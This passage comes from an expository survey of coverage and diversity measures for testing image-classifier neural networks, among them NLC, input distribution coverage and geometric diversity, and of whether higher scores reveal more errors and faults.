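4. It should respond to density, so that an image in a sparse region counts even if every activation is within its usual range.
5. It should be able to use information from the training images.
6. It should consist of matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware. Rewriting older measures in this form made them more than 100 times faster.
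7. Adding an image should have a small, constant cost.
8. It should have no settings for the tester to choose.

For neurons i and j, let o_i and o_j be their activations and E the average over the test images. Their covariance is

c_ij = E[(o_i − E[o_i])(o_j − E[o_j])].

It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For the three-neuron layer, the covariances form this matrix:

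| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/3 | −8/3 | 0 |
| B | −8/3 | 14/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row and column for C contain only zeros because its activation never changes. To get the score for a layer with m neurons, the tester adds the absolute values of all the entries and divides by their number:

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |c_ij|.

Here the sum is 38/3, and dividing by 9 gives about 1.41. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

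Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on ordinary test images and on noisy copies of just 100 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the ordinary test set raised NLC 1.03 above its value on the training images. A set of noisy copies the same size as the test set raised it by 0.05, and a set of noisy copies ten times that size raised it by 0.47. Unlike most older measures, NLC did not give the largest set the highest score.

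### Why adding tests can lower the score

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC lacks three properties that a coverage measure needs. Two of the paper's five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped develop surprise coverage, a competing measure.

The first property is monotonicity, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score. Measures that count cells have this property, but variance doesn't. Suppose a neuron's activations on two images are +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the suite still contains both original images.

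Yuan and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the original paper. They address it by updating the score only when new images would raise it and ignoring those images otherwise. In the example, adding the images at +5 and −5 would leave the score at 100.

With this solution, NLC no longer has the second property, order independence, which requires the same images to give the same score in any order. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, the variance is 25. Adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5, so the tester keeps all four images and the final score is 62.5 instead of 100.

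The review measured the effect by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for three CIFAR-10 networks, and 7.46% to 10.42% below for three ImageNet networks. These differences are much smaller than in the four-image example, but they could still change the ranking of two suites with similar scores.

The third property is boundedness, meaning the score has a known maximum. Without one, a tester can't express coverage as a percentage or set a target for when to stop. NLC values from different networks are also hard to compare. The same CIFAR-10 test set raised the score by 1.03 in one network and by 404 in another.

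The original paper also addresses NLC's lack of a maximum. Yuan and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring neuron coverage to 100% with a threshold of 0.2, even though they are far from exhausting the network's behaviour. They advise testers to raise NLC as far as they can, and they treat a score that has stopped rising as a sign that little remains to explore. But a score can also stop rising because the images lack variety, so one that has levelled off on daytime photographs might rise again when testers add photographs taken at night.

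The first and eighth requirements make it hard for NLC to have all three properties. Thresholds and buckets require arbitrary choices, but they create a fixed list of cells to cover. The 2026 review suggests that a continuous measure based on volume might at least be monotonic and independent of order. For one neuron, this could be the distance between the lowest and highest activation. Activations of +10 and −10 would give a distance of 20, and adding +5 and −5 would not change it. However, this measure would still have no maximum and would ignore gaps between the extremes.

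### What the matrix sum leaves out

Adding up the covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. The review gives an example of two layers of three neurons, where every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third are related, with a covariance of 2. Both sums are 16, so the layers get the same NLC score.

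The review suggests using the matrix's determinant instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. But if one neuron never changes, like neuron C in the earlier example, the determinant is zero however much the others vary.

Adding up the layers is also a problem because the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network the review tested, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network. The review recommends reporting each layer separately.

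### Diversity as a standard for judging coverage

The 2026 review also disputes the experiment with noisy copies. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the ordinary test set was more diverse than the noisy copies and should therefore have higher coverage. The review argues that diversity is not a ground truth for coverage, because a suite with many different unusual images could still miss most ordinary ones.

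They add that diversity depends on how one measures it, since two images can look alike to a person but produce very different activations. To illustrate this, they compared the average distribution of activations in the full CIFAR-10 test set with that of noisy copies of 100 images. The difference, where zero means identical, was about 0.00006 for 100 randomly chosen images and about 0.011 for 100 from a single cluster of similar images.

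This shows that a small set of images can be representative of a large one. It is weaker evidence that the two sets are equally diverse, because an average can stay the same when most of the images are missing. The objection to using diversity as the standard still holds, since a measure designed to track diversity has an advantage in a test that ranks suites by diversity. A more direct test is whether suites with higher scores find more errors.

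### Access, cost and unnatural images

Most measures of coverage inside the network are grey-box, a term Guo and colleagues use when the tester needs some internal information, such as activations, but not the weights. White-box measures need full access, including the weights. Neuron path coverage is white-box because the tester uses the weights to trace contributions backwards. The other measures described above are grey-box, but several also require the training images, which a company that buys a classifier may not have.

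Yuan and colleagues timed most of these measures on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using their own faster versions of the older ones:

| Measure | Tester must choose | Training images needed? | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold | No | 2.3 |
| k-multisection | Number of sections | Yes | 8.3 |
| Boundary | Nothing (margin optional) | Yes | 2.4 |
| Strong activation | Nothing (margin optional) | Yes | 2.3 |
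| Top-k neurons | k | No | 3.6 |
| Top-k patterns | k | No | 431.5 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | Layer, bound, buckets | Yes | 37.3 |
| Surprise, distance-based | Layers, bound, buckets | Yes | 432.5 |
| NLC | Nothing | Optional | 4.4 |

Distance-based surprise coverage becomes impractical with large training sets because the tester has to compare every test image with all the training images. On ImageNet, with about a million training images, computing it took more than 12 hours per test suite.

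None of these measures checks whether an image is valid. Image 3 in the three-neuron example raises boundary coverage because neuron B reaches 5.5, and would do so whether it showed a rare animal or static. NLC is especially sensitive to extreme values because variance depends on squared distances. Two meaningless images with activations of +30 and −30 would raise the variance in the review's example from 100 to 500.

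Unnatural images can efficiently raise some coverage scores because they often produce activations that training photographs don't. When Yuan and colleagues altered images to increase boundary or strong-activation coverage, the results became less recognisable, although the search produced only a handful. Surprise coverage partly guards against this with an upper bound that excludes images with extreme scores. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, which may be very surprising but is irrelevant to the task. An invalid image with a moderate score still counts, so testers have to remove invalid images before calculating coverage.

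## Measuring coverage of the input distribution

All coverage measures based on a network's internals depend on how that network was built. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two networks tested on the same images. If the neurons of one network use the sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero, a single image can bring neuron coverage close to 100%. If the other network uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, coverage will be much lower, even though the tests are just as thorough.

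Defining the cells on the images avoids this problem. EASA's boxes do this using recorded operating conditions, which most photographs lack. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) proposed learning the features from the training images instead. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) developed this idea into a measure that counts the combinations of learned features in a test suite.

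### Variational autoencoders

Input distribution coverage uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder learns to compress an image into a list of numbers, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the image from them. The numbers are coordinates in a latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels.

dSprites is a collection of artificial images that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, but only five features vary: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Dola and colleagues show an encoder with six latent dimensions, five of which correspond roughly to these features, while the sixth barely changes with the image.

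For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training maximises the average of this quantity over the training images:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is an image, q(z | x) stands for the encoder's bell curves, z is a point drawn from them, and p(z) is the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The first term is high when the decoder can restore the image from z. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's curves differ from the standard one. For one dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 2.31 for a precise code such as μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. It falls to 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but z then contains no information about the image.

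Subtracting the divergence pulls the codes of all the images towards a standard bell curve. Testers can then calculate how much of the distribution should lie in any region of the latent space, which they couldn't do with the irregular activations inside a classifier.

### From images to cells

Dola and colleagues train the autoencoder on the classifier's training images, without using the labels or the classifier. The tester then calculates coverage in six steps:

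1. Remove images outside the input distribution. The tester calculates how probable the autoencoder considers an image, trains the encoder a little further on that image alone, and calculates the probability again. A large improvement suggests that the image is unlike the training images. The tester sets the cut-off using images that clearly don't belong, such as random noise.
2. Encode the remaining images. The mean μ in each latent dimension becomes the image's coordinate.
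3. Drop the noise dimensions, which carry almost no information about the image. Dola and colleagues drop a dimension if its average KL divergence is below 0.01.
4. Cut each remaining dimension into intervals that have equal probability under the standard bell curve. Four intervals, for example, meet at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. Keep only the images in a shell that holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 99.99%. Points far from the centre are rare, and so are points very close to it, because all their coordinates must be small at once. With five dimensions, this shell runs from a distance of 0.25 to 5.22.
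6. Count the t-way combinations. A t-way combination consists of t dimensions and one interval in each, and coverage is the share of feasible combinations that at least one image reaches.

A combination is feasible if it contains at least one point in the shell. Dola and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four dSprites images, one of which the filter removes because it is entirely black. Their encoder has ten latent dimensions. Five are noise, and they divide each of the other five into four intervals. With t = 1, this gives 5 × 4 = 20 cells. The three remaining images reach 11 of them, so coverage is 55%.

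### How many cells there are

With k dimensions and |P| intervals in each, the number of cells before removing infeasible ones is

C(k, t) · |P|^t,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions out of k. Five dimensions with ten intervals each have 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 three-way cells. Six dimensions with 20 intervals each have 20 × 8,000 = 160,000.

With a shell of 99.99%, all of these cells are feasible. The outermost of 20 intervals starts at about 1.64, so a point can be in the outermost interval of three dimensions at a distance of only 1.64 × √3, or about 2.85, from the origin, well inside the shell's outer edge. Larger coordinates in the other dimensions can always move a point past the inner edge. Removing infeasible cells matters more when t is close to k. With 63 dimensions, for example, the shell begins at a distance of roughly 5, so no image in it can have all 63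 coordinates near zero.

One image covers one cell for every choice of t dimensions, so in the six-dimensional example it covers 20 of the 160,000 cells. Each choice of three dimensions has 8,000 cells, so full coverage takes at least 8,000 images, however many dimensions the code has. If each dimension independently followed a standard bell curve, 10,000 random images would cover 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^10,000 of the cells on average, or about 71%. Dola and colleagues used a six-dimensional encoder and measured 59% coverage for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

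Equal-probability intervals also make the score easier to interpret than a count of EASA's boxes, some of which may rarely occur in use. If the dimensions are independent, each of the 8,000 cells for a given choice of three dimensions holds the same share of the distribution, so covering 60% of the cells covers 60% of the distribution, as far as those three dimensions describe it. But this is the distribution of the training images, which may differ from that of the images in use.

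### The dSprites experiment

Dola and colleagues used the dSprites dataset to test whether coverage responds to new features or only to the number of images. The dataset has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 combinations. Each image is labelled with these features, so the experimenters could control exactly which ones a test suite contained. They measured coverage over five latent dimensions with ten intervals each, which gives 10,000 three-way cells.

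The experiment compared two ways of enlarging a test suite whose images had only some values of a feature, such as two of the six sizes. One was to add images with a new value, and the other was to add many more images with the old values. In one case, a suite with two sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding 221,212 more images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

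In 585 of 750 such comparisons, or 78%, adding images with new features raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images without them. The comparisons included 30 trained encoders, ten for each of three designs, so the result does not depend on a single training run. The result is also clearly better than those of most older neuron measures, which favoured larger test suites over more diverse ones.

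The result held for shape, size and both positions but not for rotation, where a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.99. Dola and colleagues suspect that the symmetry of the shapes explains this. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. A suite with rotations from 0 to 144 degrees already contains every visible rotation of a square, so adding squares with larger angles only repeats the same images. If this explanation is right, the measure was correctly unaffected by differences in recorded angle that aren't visible in the images.

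dSprites is an easy case, with five independent features, no background and training images that include nearly every combination. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary photographs, so a test this precise isn't possible there.

A comparison on handwritten digits gives weaker evidence. Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left, which covered 36% of the cells, and the rest, which covered 33%. The whole set covered 59%. Much of the difference between the whole set and each part could come from the number of images, because the parts average only 5,000 images each, and under the idealised calculation above, halving a random suite of 10,000 would reduce coverage from 71% to 46%.

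### Manifold combination coverage

Byun and colleagues define manifold combination coverage, which also divides the latent space of a variational autoencoder into intervals but counts complete combinations. Each cell specifies an interval in every dimension, so there are |P|^k cells and an image reaches exactly one:

MCC(T) = (number of different cells reached) / |P|^k.

In one example, an encoder for handwritten digits has two dimensions, each divided into ten intervals, which makes 100 cells. A suite of 45 images that deliberately excluded every 2 and 6 covered 34 cells. Some points decoded from the empty cells became 2s and 6s, and one became a 0 in a style that the suite lacked. A tester can therefore see what kind of image is missing, which is much harder to tell from an inactive neuron.

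The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions and intervals. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Ten thousand images could cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them. Three-way coverage with seven dimensions and five intervals has only 4,375 cells, and each image covers 35 of them. Dola and colleagues calculate that complete combinations would give about 10^81 cells for several of the collections they studied. They also criticise the original 2020 proposal for keeping noise dimensions and counting images outside the distribution.

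Byun and colleagues choose intervals that each hold an equal share of the training images' actual codes, while Dola and colleagues base theirs on a theoretical bell curve. Using the actual codes has the advantage of filling every interval, although particular combinations of intervals can still be empty if the dimensions are correlated. With one encoder for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the codes in one dimension were so concentrated that 9 of its 20 bell-curve intervals were empty. The encoder had 15 usable dimensions, so this one is in a fifth of all three-way choices, and about 9% of the cells could not be reached.

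Spreading images over such cells can make an unbalanced collection more representative of the training data. Byun and colleagues built suites of driving images by accepting an image only if it fell in an empty cell. They then scored how closely the distribution of steering angles in each suite matched that of the training set, with 1 meaning identical. Their suites with five intervals per dimension scored about 0.80, against 0.64 for random selection. Digits and CIFAR-10 left little room for improvement because the image pools already had equal numbers of each class.

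### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure the diversity of a suite without defining cells. They extract features with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If V is a matrix with one row of features per image, geometric diversity is

G(T) = det(V Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. G is the squared volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the images' feature vectors. Because it can be too large for a computer to store, they use its logarithm.

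Suppose three images have these features:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

To score A and B, testers multiply each row by itself and by the other row. Both A·A and B·B are 1.25, and A·B is 0.25, so the determinant is 1.25 × 1.25 − 0.25² = 1.5 and its natural logarithm is 0.41. A and C are much more alike, so their determinant is only 1.25 × 1.07 − 1.15² = 0.015, with a logarithm of −4.20. Two copies of A would have a determinant of zero, which has no logarithm, so testers must remove duplicates first.

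Adding C to the suite of A and B also reduces the determinant to zero, although the three images include no duplicates, because C's features are exactly 0.9 times A's plus 0.1 times B's. In general, a new image multiplies G by the square of its distance from the span of the existing feature vectors, so G falls whenever that distance is below 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between suites with the same number of images. The number of images also can't exceed the number of features, so a tester with a larger suite has to take features from a layer that has more of them.

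Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested geometric diversity on sets of 100 images from one class, then replaced some of the images so that the sets included two classes, then three, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose steadily as classes were added. The standard deviation of the features gave a noisier trend, and a measure based on file compression hardly changed. But classes such as deer and trucks look very different, so the experiment doesn't show whether geometric diversity would also reveal a subtler gap, such as every deer standing in daylight.

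*A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) calculates diversity from the concepts that CLIP, a model that links images with words, finds in each picture, and checks this score by its correlation with geometric diversity. Agreement is useful if the new score is faster to compute, but both scores could fail to measure the same differences between images.

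### Latent space class dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, measure how far test images lie from the centre of their class. Their latent space is the layer of the tested classifier that holds its class scores, so the tester needs those scores but no autoencoder. For each class i, the tester averages the codes of the training images to get a centre c_i. If T_i is the set of test images whose correct label is i, and s(x) is the code of image x, the dispersion of the class is

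LSCD_i = (1/|T_i|) × Σ distance(s(x), c_i),

where the sum runs over the images in T_i. The overall score is the average over the classes. If two test images of cats lie 1 and 3 from the cat centre, and two of dogs lie 4 and 6 from the dog centre, the class scores are 2 and 5 and the overall score is 3.5.

The calculation is fast because it compares each image with a single centre. For 129 networks it took under three minutes, while distance-based surprise coverage took about 100 minutes. But the tester must know every image's correct label, which the other measures here don't require.

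The scale of the score depends on the network and the images, so differences between datasets don't show how much better one test set is than another. The ordinary test sets scored 25.3 for MNIST, 6.1 for house numbers and 55.7 for German traffic signs. Vekariya and colleagues suggest comparing the test score with the training score. For MNIST, the test score was 25.3 and the training score was 25.1, which they interpret as a sign that the tests hardly went beyond familiar regions.

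They also altered images with effects such as fog and blur until the classifier mislabelled them, which raised the MNIST score to about 57. However, they had chosen these images because the classifier got them wrong, and a mislabelled image usually has class scores far from those of its correct class. The rise is therefore weak evidence that dispersion measures anything about a suite's quality that counting errors would not.

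### Counting cells and measuring spread

Cell counts and measures of spread can rank the same suites in opposite orders. Suppose an encoder has one dimension with ten intervals, numbered 1 to 10. A suite with one image in each interval covers all ten, and the variance of its positions is 8.25. A suite with five images in interval 1 and five in interval 10 covers only two, but its variance is 20.25. Aghababaeyan and colleagues similarly warn that standard deviation can be higher for two tight, distant groups than for a set in which every image is different.

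| Measure | Source of features | What the score is | Can another image lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution coverage | Autoencoder | Share of t-way cells | No |
| Manifold combination coverage | Autoencoder | Share of complete cells | No |
| Geometric diversity | VGG-16 | Logarithm of squared volume | Yes |
| Latent space class dispersion | Tested classifier | Average distance from class centres | Yes |

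A cell count shows which regions are empty but ignores the distances between images. Two nearly identical images on either side of a boundary fall in different cells, while two less similar images can fall in the same cell. Measures of spread reflect those distances but can hide large gaps. In *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that existing diversity scores largely neglect the geometric structure of a collection. They propose a score based on topology, the study of properties such as how many separate pieces and holes a shape has.

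Cell counts are better for deciding which images to collect next, while geometric diversity is convenient for choosing the most varied of several equal-sized test suites.

### Features and images that the encoder misses

A feature can affect coverage only if the encoder represents it. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole image, so it may lose small details that determine the label, such as the number on a distant speed-limit sign. Two road scenes that differ only in that number would then cover the same cells. In their ImageNet study, Dola and colleagues reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels for the autoencoder but gave the classifiers 224 by 224 versions. The autoencoder's images had about 2% as many pixels, so the coverage score could not reflect details visible only at the higher resolution. An adversarial example will also usually cover the same cells as the original photograph,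 because the two differ so little.

The dimensions can also be entangled, meaning that one dimension mixes several features or one feature spreads across several dimensions. Dola and colleagues point out that their intervals span the whole latent space, so every encoded image still falls in some cell. But a combination of three dimensions may not correspond to a combination of three real features. If fog affects two dimensions and darkness affects two others, a tester may need four-way coverage to be sure of including fog at night. Some autoencoders penalize correlated dimensions, which reduces entanglement but rarely removes it.

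Images missing from the training data, such as cows on beaches, are a more serious problem. If a tester adds such a photograph, the filter may reject it as too unlike the training data, or the encoder may place it among ordinary cow photographs. Either way, the test suite can reach 100% coverage without it. In one experiment, Dola and colleagues' filter rejected most of the handwritten digits that a test generator had brightened or darkened, although people can often still read such digits.

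The filter removes static but may also remove valid, unfamiliar images, which may be the ones a tester most needs. Filters also differ in how many images they accept, with three filters accepting between 1,628 and 1,845 of 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images. The filter that Dola and colleagues chose took about three hours to process 10,000 images, more than 99% of the total running time. A sensible precaution is to have people look at a sample of the rejected images before discarding them.

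### Settings, encoders and the number of tests

The number of intervals per dimension largely determines the coverage score, so a figure such as 70% can't be interpreted without the settings. Dola and colleagues tried 5 to 25 intervals and chose 20 because no test set exceeded 80% three-way coverage at that setting, which left room to measure improvements. Under the idealised calculation, 10,000 random images would cover nearly 100% of the cells with 10 intervals per dimension, 71% with 20 and 47% with 25.

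Some newer autoencoders replace continuous coordinates with a fixed list of codes. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses one to create test images. These codes could serve as ready-made intervals, but someone would still have to choose how many codes to use.

The encoder makes a large difference as well. These are the four that Dola and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with the number of three-way cells for 20 intervals:

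| Encoder type | Latent dimensions | After dropping noise | Three-way cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 11 | 1,320,000 |
| β-TCVAE | 64 | 11 | 1,320,000 |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 25 | 18,400,000 |
| Two-Stage VAE | 64 | 63 | 317,688,000 |

The Two-Stage VAE gave the highest coverage percentages for the same test images, despite having the most cells. Its codes were closest to the standard bell curve, so fewer of its intervals were likely to be empty. Dola and colleagues recommend choosing encoders whose codes are close to that curve. Doing so makes the coverage calculation more accurate but doesn't guarantee that the encoder has learned the features that matter for the label.

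Suites are comparable only if the tester uses the same encoder and settings for all of them. It also helps to check whether another encoder ranks them in the same order. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) compares diversity scores by their rankings instead of their values, because such scores are meant to identify the best set.

Even with a good encoder, the number of images required soon exceeds any budget. For six dimensions with 20 intervals each, the figures are:

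| Dimensions combined (t) | Cells before removing infeasible ones | Fewest images for full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 2,400,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 19,200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 6 | 64,000,000 | About 64,000,000 |

These minimums apply only if the tester can find an image for any combination. A tester who picks images at random needs far more, about 24,000 to reach 95% three-way coverage even in the idealised case. A person may also have to label each image.

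Testers can reduce the number by combining fewer dimensions or using wider intervals, but this weakens the guarantee. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions about pictures, gives an example. If a tester treats the altered image and the altered question as two factors, covering all pairs means testing every image change with every question change. Splitting each change into a type and a strength allows a smaller suite, but that suite covers only the simpler interactions. Similarly, a tester with 1,000 labeled images could cover every pair of intervals in the six-dimensional example but at most an eighth of the three-way cells.

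## Checking whether higher coverage means more errors found

Collecting and labelling images to cover more cells is worth the expense only if test suites with higher coverage or diversity find more errors. To check this, researchers score many suites for coverage or diversity, run each through a classifier and compare the scores with the errors found.

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the test suites by coverage, rank them again by errors found, and calculate how well the two orders agree. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

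### What a fair comparison requires

The suites should have the same number of images, because a larger suite tends to have both higher coverage and more errors.

The images should be natural unless the tester is worried about attacks. Byun and colleagues contrast a classifier that confuses a mule with a donkey with one that calls a donkey a cat after someone has altered the picture to deceive it. They compare looking for the first kind of mistake to checking that a program does its job, and looking for the second to checking whether an intruder can break in. A coverage measure could help with one task and be useless for the other.

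Testers should count faults as well as errors, because a suite that finds six errors with five different causes gives engineers more to fix than one that finds 12 near-identical errors.

Finally, the comparison needs a baseline of several random suites of the same size, since a single one could reveal unusually many or few faults by chance. If a suite chosen for its high coverage reveals 14 faults and the random suites reveal between 9 and 15, that is little evidence that coverage helped.

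### How suite size alone creates a correlation

Suppose images fall evenly into 100 cells and the classifier mislabels 5% of the images in every cell. Coverage can't help anyone find errors here, because no cell is worse than any other. A random suite of n images covers 100 × (1 − 0.99^n) cells on average and contains 0.05n errors:

| Images in suite | Average cells covered | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
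| 50 | 39.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 5 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 10 |
| 400 | 98.2 | 20 |

The rank correlation between coverage and errors in this table is 1. The total file size of each suite would correlate with errors just as well. If the tester instead drew many suites of 100 images each, both coverage and errors would vary by chance, and the correlation between them would be about zero.

In real networks, adding ordinary images to a test suite can raise coverage as much as adding adversarial examples does. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured k-multisection coverage on a CIFAR-10 network. This measure divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the suite reaches. A suite of 5,000 ordinary test images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead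 raised it to 64.50%. Earlier experiments had tested only the addition of adversarial examples, so they couldn't separate the effect of errors from the effect of suite size.

### What the nested suites for input distribution coverage show

Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between input distribution coverage and the number of errors found. These are by far the highest figures for any measure on natural images, but they come from test suites of very different sizes.

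Dola and colleagues took one latent dimension at a time and divided it into 20 intervals. The first test suite contained every test image in interval 1, the second added those in interval 2, and so on until the last suite contained the whole test set. For each suite, they calculated three-way coverage and counted the images that a network mislabelled. They repeated this for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three networks and every usable dimension of four encoders for each dataset.

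Each suite contains the one before it, so the number of images, the coverage and the number of errors cannot fall from one suite to the next. If coverage and errors both rise at every step, their rank correlation is 1, however much each rises. It can be lower only if some step adds no new cells or no new errors. The number of images in each suite would have predicted errors about as well.

The ImageNet study in the same paper has the same problem, because it builds its suites in the same way. It uses an encoder with 33 usable dimensions and reports a correlation of 1 for three networks. The dSprites experiment separated the number of images from the variety of their features, but it measured only coverage and had no classifier. A later experiment compared encoders on random suites of 1,000 to 10,000 images, again without counting errors. The paper also uses "fault-revealing" to mean mislabelled,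 so 50 similar mistakes count 50 times.

The nested suites show that errors are widely spread across the latent space. Dola and colleagues point out that the error count would have levelled off if newly covered intervals had contained no errors, and it did not. A tester who leaves out a large part of the latent space will therefore probably miss some errors. But a random sample would also include images from most intervals, so the result doesn't show that choosing images by coverage finds more errors than choosing them at random.

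A test suite with lower coverage could even find more errors than another suite of the same size. In the earlier wildlife example, the classifier mislabelled 20% of animals in fog and 0.3% of images overall. A suite of 1,000 fog photographs would have low coverage but find about 200 errors, while a random suite of 1,000 would have higher coverage and find only about three. The errors in the fog suite might all come from one fault, though, which is another reason to count both errors and faults.

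Dola and colleagues also compared coverage with results from mutation testing, which deliberately damages a network, for example by changing how it is trained. The mutation score is the share of damaged networks that a test suite detects. They split the Fashion-MNIST test set into 4,000 pictures of footwear and bags and 6,000 pictures of clothing. The clothing suite had higher coverage, 36.67% against 25.17%, but a lower mutation score, 80.64% against 91.93%. On MNIST, the suite with higher coverage also had the higher mutation score. Neither suite in a pair contains the other, so the one with higher coverage could still detect fewer damaged networks, as happened on Fashion-MNIST. Two pairs of suites are too few to establish a trend.

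### Estimating faults by clustering

Counting faults requires a way to decide which errors belong together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues start with all the images that the tested network mislabels, including those in its training set so that they have more examples to group. They describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, which they also use to measure diversity, along with the image's correct class and the class the tested network predicted. They compress these descriptions into fewer dimensions with UMAP, then use HDBSCAN to set aside isolated images as noise and find dense groups of similar images, each of which counts as one fault.

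One of the CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled 1,707 test images and 1,173 training images. The procedure found 187 clusters and treated 56 of the test images as noise. It found between 85 and 187 clusters across six combinations of network and dataset.

The number of faults counted for the same errors depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings, chose those that gave the most compact and well-separated clusters, and inspected the clusters' features by eye. The method also ignores any error that doesn't resemble enough others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because frequent mistakes usually matter more, but a tester of a safety-critical system may care most about a rare one.

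To check whether the clusters behave like faults, they retrained the network on its original training images plus 85% of the images in one cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters:

| Network | Accuracy on held-out images from the same cluster | Accuracy on the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
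| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The clusters contain only mistakes, so the original networks had zero accuracy on these images. The large gap between the columns is good evidence that the same repair works on images in the same cluster.

The retraining result is weaker evidence that the errors in a cluster share a cause. The clustering used the correct and predicted classes, so a large cluster could consist mainly of cats that the network classified as dogs. Training on more of these cats would make the network more likely to predict "cat", even if it had misclassified them for different reasons. Some of the 27.74% may also come from retraining itself, because a retrained network makes different mistakes on borderline images. Retraining without any images from the clusters would show how large that effect is. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is only indirect.

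### Geometric diversity in suites of equal size

With these fault estimates, Aghababaeyan and colleagues could compare suites fairly. For each combination of network and dataset, they drew 60 random suites of 100 natural test images, and 60 more at each of the sizes 200, 300, 400 and 1,000. They calculated correlations separately for each size, so suite size could not produce them. This gave 30 settings in which to test each measure:

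| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation with faults |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 of 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 of 30 |

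The seven coverage measures had significant positive correlations with faults in 18 of 210 settings. Chance alone would produce about five. So there may be a weak relationship in some cases, but it wasn't consistent across networks for any measure.

The correlations between geometric diversity and the number of faults were roughly 0.25 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.31, the more diverse of two random test suites will contain more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a suite picked by coin toss. This estimate ignores ties and assumes that diversity and fault counts both roughly follow bell curves.

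The gain can still be useful, since calculating diversity requires no labels. The CIFAR-10 network with 187 clusters mislabels about 17 of every 100 test images. If all the clusters were equally common, those 17 errors would belong to about 16 different clusters. Under the same assumptions, the most diverse of 60 random suites would reveal about 19 faults, two or three more than average. The tester would have to label about 15 more random images to find that many extra faults.

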